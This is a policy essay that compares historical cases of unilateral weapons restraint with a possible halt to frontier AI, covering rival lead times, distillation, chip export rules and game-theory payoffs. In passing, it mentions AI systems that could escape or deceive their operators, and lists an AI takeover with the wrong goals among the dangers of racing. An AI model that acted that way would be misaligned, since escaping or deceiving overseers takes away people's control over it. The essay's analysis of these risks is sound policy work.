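The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed forces, answered that the Soviets would not hesitate to build the hydrogen bomb and might take American restraint for weakness, according to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. On 31 January 1950 President Truman asked three senior advisers whether the Soviets could build it. They said yes, and he concluded that he had no choice. He announced that day only that he had told the commission to "continue its work", but in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The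 New York Review of Books.

The United States never held back from developing the hydrogen bomb, so the evidence is about what the Soviets would have done if it had. Andrei Sakharov, who did much of the design work on the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, already understood what the weapon could do. He thought Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of stupidity, and would have gone ahead anyway.

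Soviet work had begun before Truman's decision. In a September 1945 memo to Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project, a physicist suggested using atomic explosions to fuse light atoms, according to Goncharov, a Soviet weapons physicist. Espionage helped the early theory, but Soviet scientists had many of the important ideas themselves. In June 1948 the government assigned the physicist Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Sakharov, to study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible (AIP's *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*).

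Sakharov was a young scientist in 1950, guessing at the thoughts of leaders who did not confide in him. His claim also covers only whether the Soviets would have continued, and the records suggest that American decisions affected how fast they worked. The Soviet government formally ordered the hydrogen bomb on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. In November 1952 the United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device, called Mike. A month later Beria, citing reports of the test, told Kurchatov that finishing the Soviet design was of the highest importance.

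In August 1953 the Soviets tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, so people often put them only ten months behind the United States. But that bomb worked on a different principle from Mike, the American bomb. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) pointed out that the first Soviet test of a corresponding design came in November 1955, three years after Mike.

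Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, used these dates to ask whether restraint would have been dangerous. His *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* supposes that the United States had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then taken as long to develop its own device as it really did. It would have exploded that device in April 1956, about five months after the Soviets' 1955 test. York thought a late American programme would have moved faster than that, since theoretical work would have continued and an alarmed country would have supported the programme. The United States would also have had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union throughout. York concluded that Oppenheimer's committee had been right. York and Sakharov could both be correct, because restraint may add little danger even if it fails to stop a rival.

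### Nuclear tests

In the 1950s, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests alarmed people in many countries. On 31 March 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping and called on the United States and Britain to stop too. Both went ahead with the tests they had already planned. The United States carried out 77 tests that year, more than in any previous year, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September.

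President Eisenhower had meanwhile offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open. The Soviets tested two more bombs in the first days of November. After that, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tested none for almost three years, although no treaty prevented them. The arrangement weakened over time. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first, and in February 1960 France, which had never joined the pause, tested its first bomb.

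The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists in July 1961 that tests would resume. Sakharov sent him a note arguing that this would mainly help the Americans, and Khrushchev ridiculed him in front of the other guests at a banquet. Khrushchev was then confronting the West over Berlin, and his armed forces had new warheads to test. From 1 September the Soviets carried out more than fifty tests in about two months. One of them, on 30 October, was Tsar Bomba, the most powerful nuclear explosion in history. Sakharov afterwards began urging Soviet leaders to stop testing in the atmosphere, according to the Nuclear Museum.

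The Soviets must have been preparing during the pause, because nobody can organise a nuclear test series that large in a few days. American instruments, which could detect an explosion within hours, could not detect a decision to prepare for one. The Americans had prepared less and did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed on 3 September 1961 that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, without inspections. Khrushchev refused. Kennedy tried again on 10 June 1963 in a speech at American University. He said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and announced talks in Moscow. Soviet newspapers printed the speech. Three weeks later Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, and the three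 countries signed one on 5 August.

In 1963 Khrushchev agreed to roughly the same test ban he had turned down two years earlier. By then each side had completed another big series of tests, so it had less to lose by stopping, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. The treaty still allowed underground tests, because they were hard to tell from earthquakes without inspections, and the two sides could not agree on inspections. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before it, but neither tested in the atmosphere again, and the fallout from their tests largely ended.

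### Biological weapons

President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. His government did not much want these weapons. Officials considered them slow and unpredictable, and worried that a biological arsenal was cheap enough for many poorer countries to copy. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying "we'll nuke 'em" about anyone who used germs against the United States.

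Nixon also supported a British proposal for a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but has no system of inspections.

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty. By 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that were civilian in name, and tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk gave Western governments a hint of the programme, but they learned how big it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

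Some Soviet scientists thought they were keeping up with a hidden American biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, who later helped to run Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe the United States had really stopped. They could not easily have checked, because defensive research on germs uses much of the same equipment as weapons work. American counter-intelligence may have made the suspicion worse. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that it had used double agents to pass Moscow false reports of a secret American programme.

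Soviet biologists also had their own reasons to want the programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) how the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new kinds of weapon. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind after decades of political interference, and military money was a way to rebuild it. The Soviet programme would probably have expanded even if Nixon had kept the American one. American restraint didn't stop the expansion, and the treaty gave the Soviets a reason to hide it better. But the United States lost little by giving up weapons it had no plans to use.

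### Short-range nuclear weapons in 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, and take nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He had telephoned the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, to tell him first (History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016)). Eight days later Gorbachev announced largely matching cuts.

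Both governments were afraid that the Soviet Union would lose control of its weapons as it fell apart. Sokov and Potter report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that an opposition movement in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize some, and that the Soviet army had begun moving short-range weapons out of most of the outlying republics before Bush spoke. Gorbachev also needed to save money. According to CHNM, a history centre at George Mason University, an internal CIA study speculated that he answered so quickly to show Washington that he was still in charge after the attempted coup of August 1991.

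Bush also had the coup in mind. According to Soviet notes in the National Security Archive's *Main Content of the Conversation* (1991), the American envoy Reginald Bartholomew told Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev that Bush had personally asked for a major initiative after the coup failed.

Two days earlier Bartholomew had discussed the details with Soviet officials. The National Security Archive's *Record of the Main Content of Consultations* (1991) shows that each side asked whether the other would keep any short-range nuclear weapons on land, and each said it would not. The talks went less smoothly on weapons that either side still valued. The Soviets proposed also storing the short-range bombs carried by aircraft, and Bartholomew replied that the Pentagon would not like it. The Americans proposed eliminating land-based missiles with several warheads, a Soviet strength. A Soviet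 general objected that this would leave America with twice as many long-range warheads as the Soviets, when the two sides had about the same number.

No inspectors checked the 1991 cuts. Gorbachev had suggested a treaty with verification, but the United States was not ready to negotiate one. According to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, the pledges were only politically binding. Disagreements soon followed, including one over the promise both sides had made to move some warheads to "central storage". The Americans took this to mean places far from the ships and aircraft that would carry the warheads. The Russians meant any store run by the responsible department of their defence ministry, including some at naval bases. In 2004 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the pledges, but in 2018 it called them "fully relevant".

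The cuts were nonetheless very large. By one respected estimate, the Soviet Union had almost 22,000 short-range weapons in 1991. Russia had about 5,000 by the early 2000s, a fall of about 77 per cent. That is close to the 75 per cent that Russia reports, though it never published a starting figure. Russia seems to have kept destroying warheads even after saying it was no longer bound. Sokov and Potter judge the exchange a success, with deeper reductions than any treaty had achieved.

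### The German bomb

In 1942 the German government decided against a full-scale effort to build an atomic bomb because it did not expect one to be ready in time to affect the war. Physicists continued a small project on nuclear reactors. Germany had not acted out of restraint and did not want to reveal its decision, so its enemies continued to assume that it was trying to build a bomb.

An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that the German threat had largely subsided by the time the Manhattan Project got going. That describes Germany fairly, but the Americans did not know it until two years later, in November 1944, when their scientific intelligence team reached Strasbourg and found papers showing that the German work was still at an early stage.

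The American atomic bomb project continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because Germany was no longer a threat, and he is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its bomb in July and used two against Japan in August.

Fear of a German bomb had persuaded many scientists to join the Manhattan Project, but the people running it had other reasons to finish. The war with Japan continued, and officials had discussed a Japanese naval base as a possible target as early as May 1943. The government had also spent about $2 billion and would have had trouble justifying that to Congress without a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after taking charge and had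 run the project on that basis.

This is good evidence that a programme can outlast the rival that prompted it, but weaker evidence about peacetime, when a government that learns its main competitor has stopped is usually not fighting another enemy.

### When rivals followed and when they didn't

The table treats the two test halts separately because they had such different results.

| What one state gave up | Could rivals see it? | Did it invite an answer? | What the rival did |
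|---|---|---|---|
| US hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 (advisers proposed it, but Truman refused) | They could have detected tests but not research | Fermi and Rabi wanted to | Built the bomb, having begun work earlier |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Yes, but not preparations for new ones | Yes | Matched the halt for almost three years, then resumed |
| US atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Signed a treaty within two months |
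| US biological weapons, 1969 | Only in part | Yes | Signed a treaty and secretly expanded its programme |
| US short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Only in part | Yes | Matched most of the cuts within days |
| German bomb effort, 1942 | Not until late 1944 | No | The United States kept building |

The rival's own motives explain most of the difference. Khrushchev rejected a ban on atmospheric tests while he had warheads to test and accepted one when he didn't. Gorbachev wanted short-range weapons out of the republics before Bush offered him anything. But Bush's restraint in 1991 also had an effect, because Gorbachev then agreed to destroy warheads, a much bigger step than moving them to safer places.

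Military value mattered almost as much. Williams (2026), in *Disarmament by Replacement*, argues that states have often given up weapons they no longer needed but almost never ones they still valued. She counts biological weapons among those that states gave up once something else did the same job. This fits Nixon's decision well but fits the Soviet Union badly, because the Soviets also had nuclear weapons to fall back on and still built up their biological programme. Two governments can value the same weapon differently. Nearly every state expects frontier AI to become more valuable, so a government that gave it up today would be in a position closer to Truman's in 1950 than to Bush's in 1991.

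Being able to see a rival's restraint helps, but how much it helps depends on what each side wants. In 1991 both sides wanted the weapons gone, so they did not need inspections. With biological weapons, neither side could see into the other's laboratories, so Soviet scientists who were cheating could believe that the Americans were too. During the pause in testing, each side could tell at once whether the other had broken it, which probably helped it last as long as it did. But the Soviets could still prepare in secret and get a head start.

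Kennedy and Bush both said clearly what they were stopping and what they hoped to get in return. Such an invitation gives the other state's leader something to show his own generals. An invitation is not enough alone, since it did not prevent the Soviet biological programme. But a government that stopped a secret project without telling anyone would be in Germany's position, and would have no reason to expect its rivals to slow down.

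### What a handful of cases can't settle

There are very few of these cases, and historians know them well because something dramatic happened. All but one involve the same two countries, and most come from a period when no other country seriously competed with them in the weapons concerned. None shows how three or four rivals would behave.

When restraint prevents an arms race, it leaves little evidence, so a list of famous arms races will tend to make restraint look less effective than it is. In 1964, for example, the United States cancelled Project Pluto, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that would have spread radioactive material along its route. Long-range rockets could do the job better, and some officials also worried that the Soviets would feel they had to build a similar missile. As far as anyone knows, the Soviets did not build one at the time, and Russia announced one only in 2018.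 Nobody can say whether the American decision delayed it, because there was no Soviet race to study.

There is also a bias in the other direction. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), the historian Adam Tooze observes that people facing an uncertain future tend to choose historical comparisons with reassuring endings. One of his examples is the nuclear arms race, which people remember as something governments managed. If the Cuban crisis had ended in war, there would be no 1963 treaty to learn from.

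### Whether nuclear history is a good guide to AI

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026), a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, thinks the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI has become too influential. She examines three parts of it: who has command, what safety means, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project. On command, she points out that an American president alone can order a nuclear launch, whereas the heads of a few companies decide whether to release a frontier model. She finds the comparison useful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility. But the harm from a released model comes later and indirectly, when people misuse it, and releasing a powerful tool to the public has no nuclear equivalent.

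Her point limits what these cases can show. American law in 1950 gave the government control of all work on atomic weapons, so if Truman had said no, there would have been no American hydrogen bomb. If a president cancelled an agency's AI project today, several companies would still be building frontier AI, and foreign governments would watch those companies. The General Advisory Committee also wanted the public to know that the hydrogen bomb had no known or foreseeable civilian use. A government that held back from AI in general would give up medicines, software and economic growth as well as a weapon.

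The best reply is that the cases are evidence about how governments behave more than about bombs. Fear, money and domestic politics influence whether a leader believes a rival's promise and what he does if he believes it, and they would affect decisions about AI too. In a related argument, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) accepts that no historical comparison is perfect but holds that nuclear arms control offers the longest record of hostile superpowers developing checks that both could rely on when the stakes were very high. Gibbons's objection about companies also applies less to an agency project, because a government can start or stop one by itself.

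*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), a newsletter by a nuclear weapons analyst, argues that people designing limits on AI can learn from the long and difficult history of nuclear verification, including how tedious and important definitions are. The dispute over what counted as "central storage" is one example, and "frontier AI" would be much harder to define.

But relying on nuclear examples alone could make restraint look easier than it would be. Missiles and test explosions are conspicuous, and civilians have no use for either. AI is more like biology, because the same laboratory or data centre can do harmless or dangerous work and looks much the same from outside either way. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons may therefore be a closer precedent than Kennedy's or Bush's nuclear restraint, and the Soviet Union responded to it by secretly expanding its own biological weapons programme.

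## What rivals would do if one government stopped building advanced AI

A government that wants to hold back from AI could decline to run an agency project while its country's companies carry on, or it could halt frontier AI development throughout its territory. Rivals would react very differently to these two choices, though people often argue about restraint as if they were one decision.

If the United States cancelled every secret AI project in its security agencies, other countries would not slow down much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still release their next models, the NSA could still buy them, and officials in Beijing would see the same products and data centres as before. Those officials might not even believe the projects had ended. China would be somewhat safer from any special tools the agencies had been making, such as models trained to break into Chinese networks, but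 it would have almost the same reasons to build advanced AI. Cancelling a project can still make sense, because a system that nobody builds can't escape or deceive its operators.

A territorial halt would forbid every developer in the country to train models above some level of capability. It would also have to cover companies' foreign offices, such as Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. If American companies stopped training but kept selling their existing models, rivals could keep learning from them. If the companies kept training and stopped only their releases, rivals would have nothing new to copy but would reasonably suspect a secret race.

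### How a halt would affect rivals

If the United States stopped building advanced AI, other countries would still have their own reasons to build it, but their developers would no longer have a leader to copy. Their governments might feel less threatened but also see a chance to win.

China had large plans for AI before anyone talked about a race to superintelligence. A 2017 government plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In January 2025, state investors set up an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). That August, the government announced "AI Plus", a policy to spread AI through industry, health care and public services. An American halt would not make these plans less attractive. But the fund is less than a tenth of the $100 billion that Chessen and Martell thought a single frontier model might soon cost to train, so it looks like support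 for an industry rather than a crash programme.

American allies have state programmes too. In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build national models, helped them get chips, and set a target of at least 95 per cent of the performance of the leading foreign models. In January 2026 it dropped the team led by Naver, the country's biggest internet company, whose model used a component from China's Alibaba. South Korea wants to depend less on foreign suppliers, and it would have more reason to do so if American suppliers stopped improving their models.

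*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Very few of those projects could have trained a frontier model, so the survey is better evidence of how many people want to build AGI than of how many would succeed.

How much a halt would calm other governments depends on how much fear drives them now. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had created and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race. Some Chinese companies do have that ambition, including Alibaba, whose chief executive named artificial superintelligence as its goal in September 2025. But if Ó hÉigeartaigh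 is right about the government, an American halt would reassure Beijing without slowing Chinese developers much, because they are mostly working to serve customers and domestic policy. Reassurance would matter more if Chinese leaders later came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

The chance to win would tempt companies as well as governments. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. If American models stopped improving, many of their customers would eventually look for something better, and investors would pay for the capacity to serve them. In Gan's model, too, rivals can speed up when one of several labs holds back.

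### How far behind the followers are

A lead in AI is easiest to interpret as the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. Most published figures compare closed models, which companies keep on their own machines, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures are a reasonable guide to the gap between the United States and China.

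*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the smallest recent estimate of the gap between open-weight models and the leading ones. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index of general ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading model now scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so a single figure can make a follower look closer or further behind than it usually is.

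Most other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average of four months in early 2026. It also found that in cybersecurity, the skill that most interests the NSA, the best open-weight model in October was six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute had put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten (The Decoder, *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*).

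The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, sometimes by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to real ability. All these figures also leave out models that companies use only internally, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with such models. Three months is therefore a low estimate of the American lead, and the true lead could be more than twice as long.

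### How much followers learn from the leader

Even without stealing anything, a follower can see from a leader's products which abilities are possible and what customers will pay for. It can also distil the leader's models. Anthropic said in September that nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models looked like distillation, and it named the Chinese developers Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (陳, 2026, *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*, a Taiwanese summary of Reuters reporting). Moonshot had already denied that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation, and credited its own design improvements.

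OpenAI and Anthropic then made distillation harder, which was a rough test of how much the followers needed it. Z.ai had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Moonshot has reportedly started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead (Constantin, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, 2026).

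But Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after the defences had tightened. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, acknowledges that Chinese developers had produced little of note for the previous two months, but treats the new model as a direct counterexample to the claim that they depend entirely on distillation. The model is good evidence against total dependence, though Moonshot could still have used answers it had collected earlier or from companies with weaker defences. On this evidence, copying saves followers time, but they could make progress without it.

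If the halt included every American company, Moonshot could not switch to another leader whose models were still improving. Its researchers could still distil the old models, but would gain little once their own were just as good. They would then have to find out for themselves what works, and pay for the failed experiments that a follower can usually avoid.

### American chips

Followers also depend on American chips, but a halt alone would not cut off their access to them. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

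On 19 November the United States began to close this route with a new rule that requires a licence before a foreign data centre can give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Its next major model, Kimi K4, might then not appear until the middle of 2027. 陳 adds that chips inside China could not fill the gap. 陳 also says that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia, rented more computing power in Europe and planned to discuss training on Chinese chips.

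If nobody published a better open-weight model before July 2027, the gap on Raschka's measure would reach about ten months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a similar figure of up to nine months. These are forecasts for bad cases, and the people behind the Moonshot estimate are anonymous. The rule also allows licences, so a complete loss of access is not certain.

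If the United States halted its own AI developers, it would have to decide what to do with their chips. If it dropped its export controls, American data centres could sell or rent a great deal of idle capacity, and about a seventh of the American share would be enough to double China's. The halt could then speed up the followers it was meant to slow. If the government kept its controls, followers would still be short of chips and would no longer have a leader to follow.

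### How long a halt would delay the technology

Suppose the leader is 12 months from a dangerous level of capability and the follower is three months behind. After the leader halts, the follower copies its work at the leader's old speed and catches up in three months. It then has to make the remaining 12 months' worth of progress alone. At half the leader's speed this takes 24 months, so the follower reaches the dangerous level 27 months after the halt. A follower that never needed to copy the leader would continue at full speed and reach it after 15 months.

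A follower that is *g* months behind the leader reaches the dangerous level after *g* + *T*/*s* months, where *T* is the number of months the leader would have needed to reach that level and *s* is the follower's speed when working alone divided by the leader's speed. The table uses *g* = 3 and *T* = 12.

| Follower's speed alone, compared with the leader's | Months until it reaches the level | Change from 12 months without a halt |
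|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 51 | 39 months later |
| Half | 27 | 15 months later |
| The same | 15 | 3 months later |
| One and a third times | 12 | No change |
| One and a half times | 11 | 1 month earlier |

The last column shows when anyone first reaches the level. A halt doesn't delay a fully independent follower, which would take 15 months either way. The halt only removes the leader, which would have arrived three months sooner. With a gap of seven months, as in cybersecurity, the follower would arrive after 31 months at half speed and 19 at full speed.

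The technology still arrives at every speed in the table, since preventing it would require the follower to stop as well. But for the halt to bring the date forward, the follower has to go a third faster than the leader did. That could happen if investors moved their money to the follower, or if the halt released a large number of chips. With export controls in place it seems unlikely, and a speed between half and full is more plausible. Moonshot's forecast would imply half speed if each major model were an equal step forward, though Moonshot attributed the slowdown to a loss of chips, not to the loss of a leader.

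The result also depends on which government stops. If China stopped instead, American companies would have one less competitor, but they would lose access to almost nothing they needed to copy. They would still reach advanced AI after 12 months unless the reduced competition led them to slow down.

### The case for racing

Supporters of racing can accept all of this and still oppose a halt, because AGI built later by a less careful government may be worse than AGI built sooner by their own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing but set out the case for it fairly. The case depends on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, a nation's security therefore depends on who that is, and some rival is racing or will race.

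A further argument is that racing can make AI safer. Researchers learn most about controlling advanced systems by studying the most advanced ones, and may soon use those systems to do the research. A country that stopped building them would lose some of its best safety work. Aschenbrenner, who expected a government AGI project, thought a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead by slowing down at the critical time to get safety right. It could also negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. The 2016 race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this argument some support, because its leader takes more precautions when it is further ahead.

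Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare the two positions using simple payoffs. Each number is the value, for one state, of the choices that it and its rival make.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After the two authors' objections | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, a state should race whatever its rival does, because racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Since both states reason this way, both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

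The two authors reduce the value of a race between the states to 1 because it increases several dangers at once: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse, a war to stop a rival from winning, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Making AI do what its developers intend would prevent only the takeover. Preventing the others would require laws, treaties and time for institutions to adapt. Speed also hinders safety research, because doubling the pace of progress halves the time researchers have to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

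The value assigned to racing alone drops from 4 to 3 because domination might require an enormous lead, which is hard to keep. Rivals can steal the weights, distil the models or sabotage the data centres.

### What would make holding back worthwhile

These objections don't quite reverse the conclusion. In the second row, racing and holding back are equally good against a rival that holds back, but racing is better against one that races, by 1 to 0. A state that couldn't affect its rival's choice would therefore never do worse by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no rival is certain to race, and that a state which holds back makes its rivals substantially less likely to do so. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

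The payoffs show how large that influence has to be. Suppose the rival is sure to race if the state races, and races with probability *p* if the state holds back. With the payoffs in the second row, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 3(1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is below two thirds. With the payoffs in the first row, *p* would have to be below one third. The two authors warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so these thresholds are illustrative. But they show that a state can reasonably hold back even if its rival will probably race, as long as a race between the two would be bad enough.

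Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, add objections specific to Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States might lose the race, or might provoke a war by appearing close to winning it. Even if it won, an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. They also question whether an American government would use its lead to work on safety, since the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals. This last criticism is slightly unfair, because the administration had set up early government access to frontier models, although Trump shortened the planned access period to protect the lead.

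### How much of a lead there is to spend

By the smallest estimate, the United States could spend about three months on safety before China caught up. That is roughly four times as long as OpenAI's pause before it released GPT-6 Astra, but it probably wouldn't be enough to fix a problem that required a new way of training models. The gap on private tests is eight to ten months, which would be much more useful.

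No American company can use the national lead to slow down on its own, however, because its closest competitors are also American. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's general index in October, with Google's best model close behind. If one of these companies paused for three months, it would fall behind the other two long before any Chinese company caught up. To carry out Aschenbrenner's plan, the government would have to impose a temporary halt on all of them at once.

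How much ground a leader would lose by pausing temporarily depends on how much its followers rely on it. If the leader pauses for six months, a follower that starts three months behind could catch up in three months. If it then moves at half speed because it has no one to follow, it ends the pause one and a half months ahead, measured at the leader's normal pace. The leader resumes at full speed and draws level three months later. But a follower that doesn't need a leader ends the pause three months ahead and can stay there. So if China advances mainly by copying American models, as some people say, an American pause would do fairly little damage to the American lead. It would do a lot of damage only if Chinese developers are good enough to carry on alone.

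Opponents of racing argue that leads are hard to keep, but the distillation defences and the chip rule may lengthen the American lead in 2027, which would make Aschenbrenner's plan more practical. Their claim that no race has begun is also weaker than it was in 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing down competitors as one of the two priorities of a state that races, and the November rule does that. But American policy has not been consistent, since the government has also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

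Nobody has measured how much one government's restraint would influence its rivals, though the case against racing depends on that influence. Past cases of restraint offer conflicting evidence. A Chinese company with paying customers would have little reason to stop just because an American company had.

Rendall and colleagues also recommend that a government do safety research and give the results away, because no state wants another to lose control of a superintelligence. A government can do this without halting AI development or trusting its rival. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Some AI safety methods would be harder to give away, since a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better weapon.

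## Making restraint depend on what rivals do

A government that expects its rivals to carry on if it stops can offer to hold back for as long as they hold back too. Kennedy made this kind of offer about atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963. Whether such restraint lasts depends on what each government would do if it were sure the other had stopped. A government that would build anyway is unlikely to keep its promise, but if both would stop, their main task is to convince each other that they have.

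### Two kinds of game

Supporters of racing describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint and builds only because it fears the other will.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a normal pace of development and a faster one that neglects precautions. One country is certain to reach AGI first and gains *A*, while the other gains a smaller amount, *B*, by adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one hurries, the slower one's chance falls to *x*. If either hurries, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

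Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2, *x* is 25 per cent and *c* is 1. One country's average payoffs are then:

| | Rival keeps to the normal pace | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps to the normal pace | 6 | 3 |
| It hurries | 7 | 5 |

Both countries therefore hurry and end up with 5, when they could have had 6.

Hurrying improves a country's expected share of the gains by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 here. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever this improvement is more than *c*. If *c* were 4, a country facing a patient rival would get 6 by being patient too and 4 by hurrying. It would still hurry against a rival that hurried, because the danger would exist either way. Abraham and colleagues therefore leave open which game governments are playing, despite their title.

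Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It builds | 2 | 1 |

(Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their own description of the game. The figures above follow the description.)

Supporters of racing believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, a rival would have good reason to attack a project to build it before the project was finished. Losing control of the system would mean losing control of something stronger than any army. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it to overthrow their own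 government. A state that wants to survive should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

The two papers differ partly because they allow governments different choices. In Abraham and colleagues' RAND model, AGI always arrives and a country chooses only how fast to go, whereas Katzke and Futerman let both sides abstain from building it. The papers also differ on whether the danger grows with the prize. Katzke and Futerman think a system able to defeat every army must be extremely dangerous to its owner. Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the danger as independent, but acknowledge that linking them could change the result.

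Katzke and Futerman are right that nobody can consistently expect an AI system to have unlimited power and pose no risk. But officials can be inconsistent, or can expect AI to bring a useful military advantage without much danger. One such government is enough to prevent mutual restraint. If Chinese leaders thought they were in a prisoner's dilemma, they would build the system whatever the United States did, and an American government that knew this would build one too, even if it would have preferred that both hold back.

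### How much trust restraint needs

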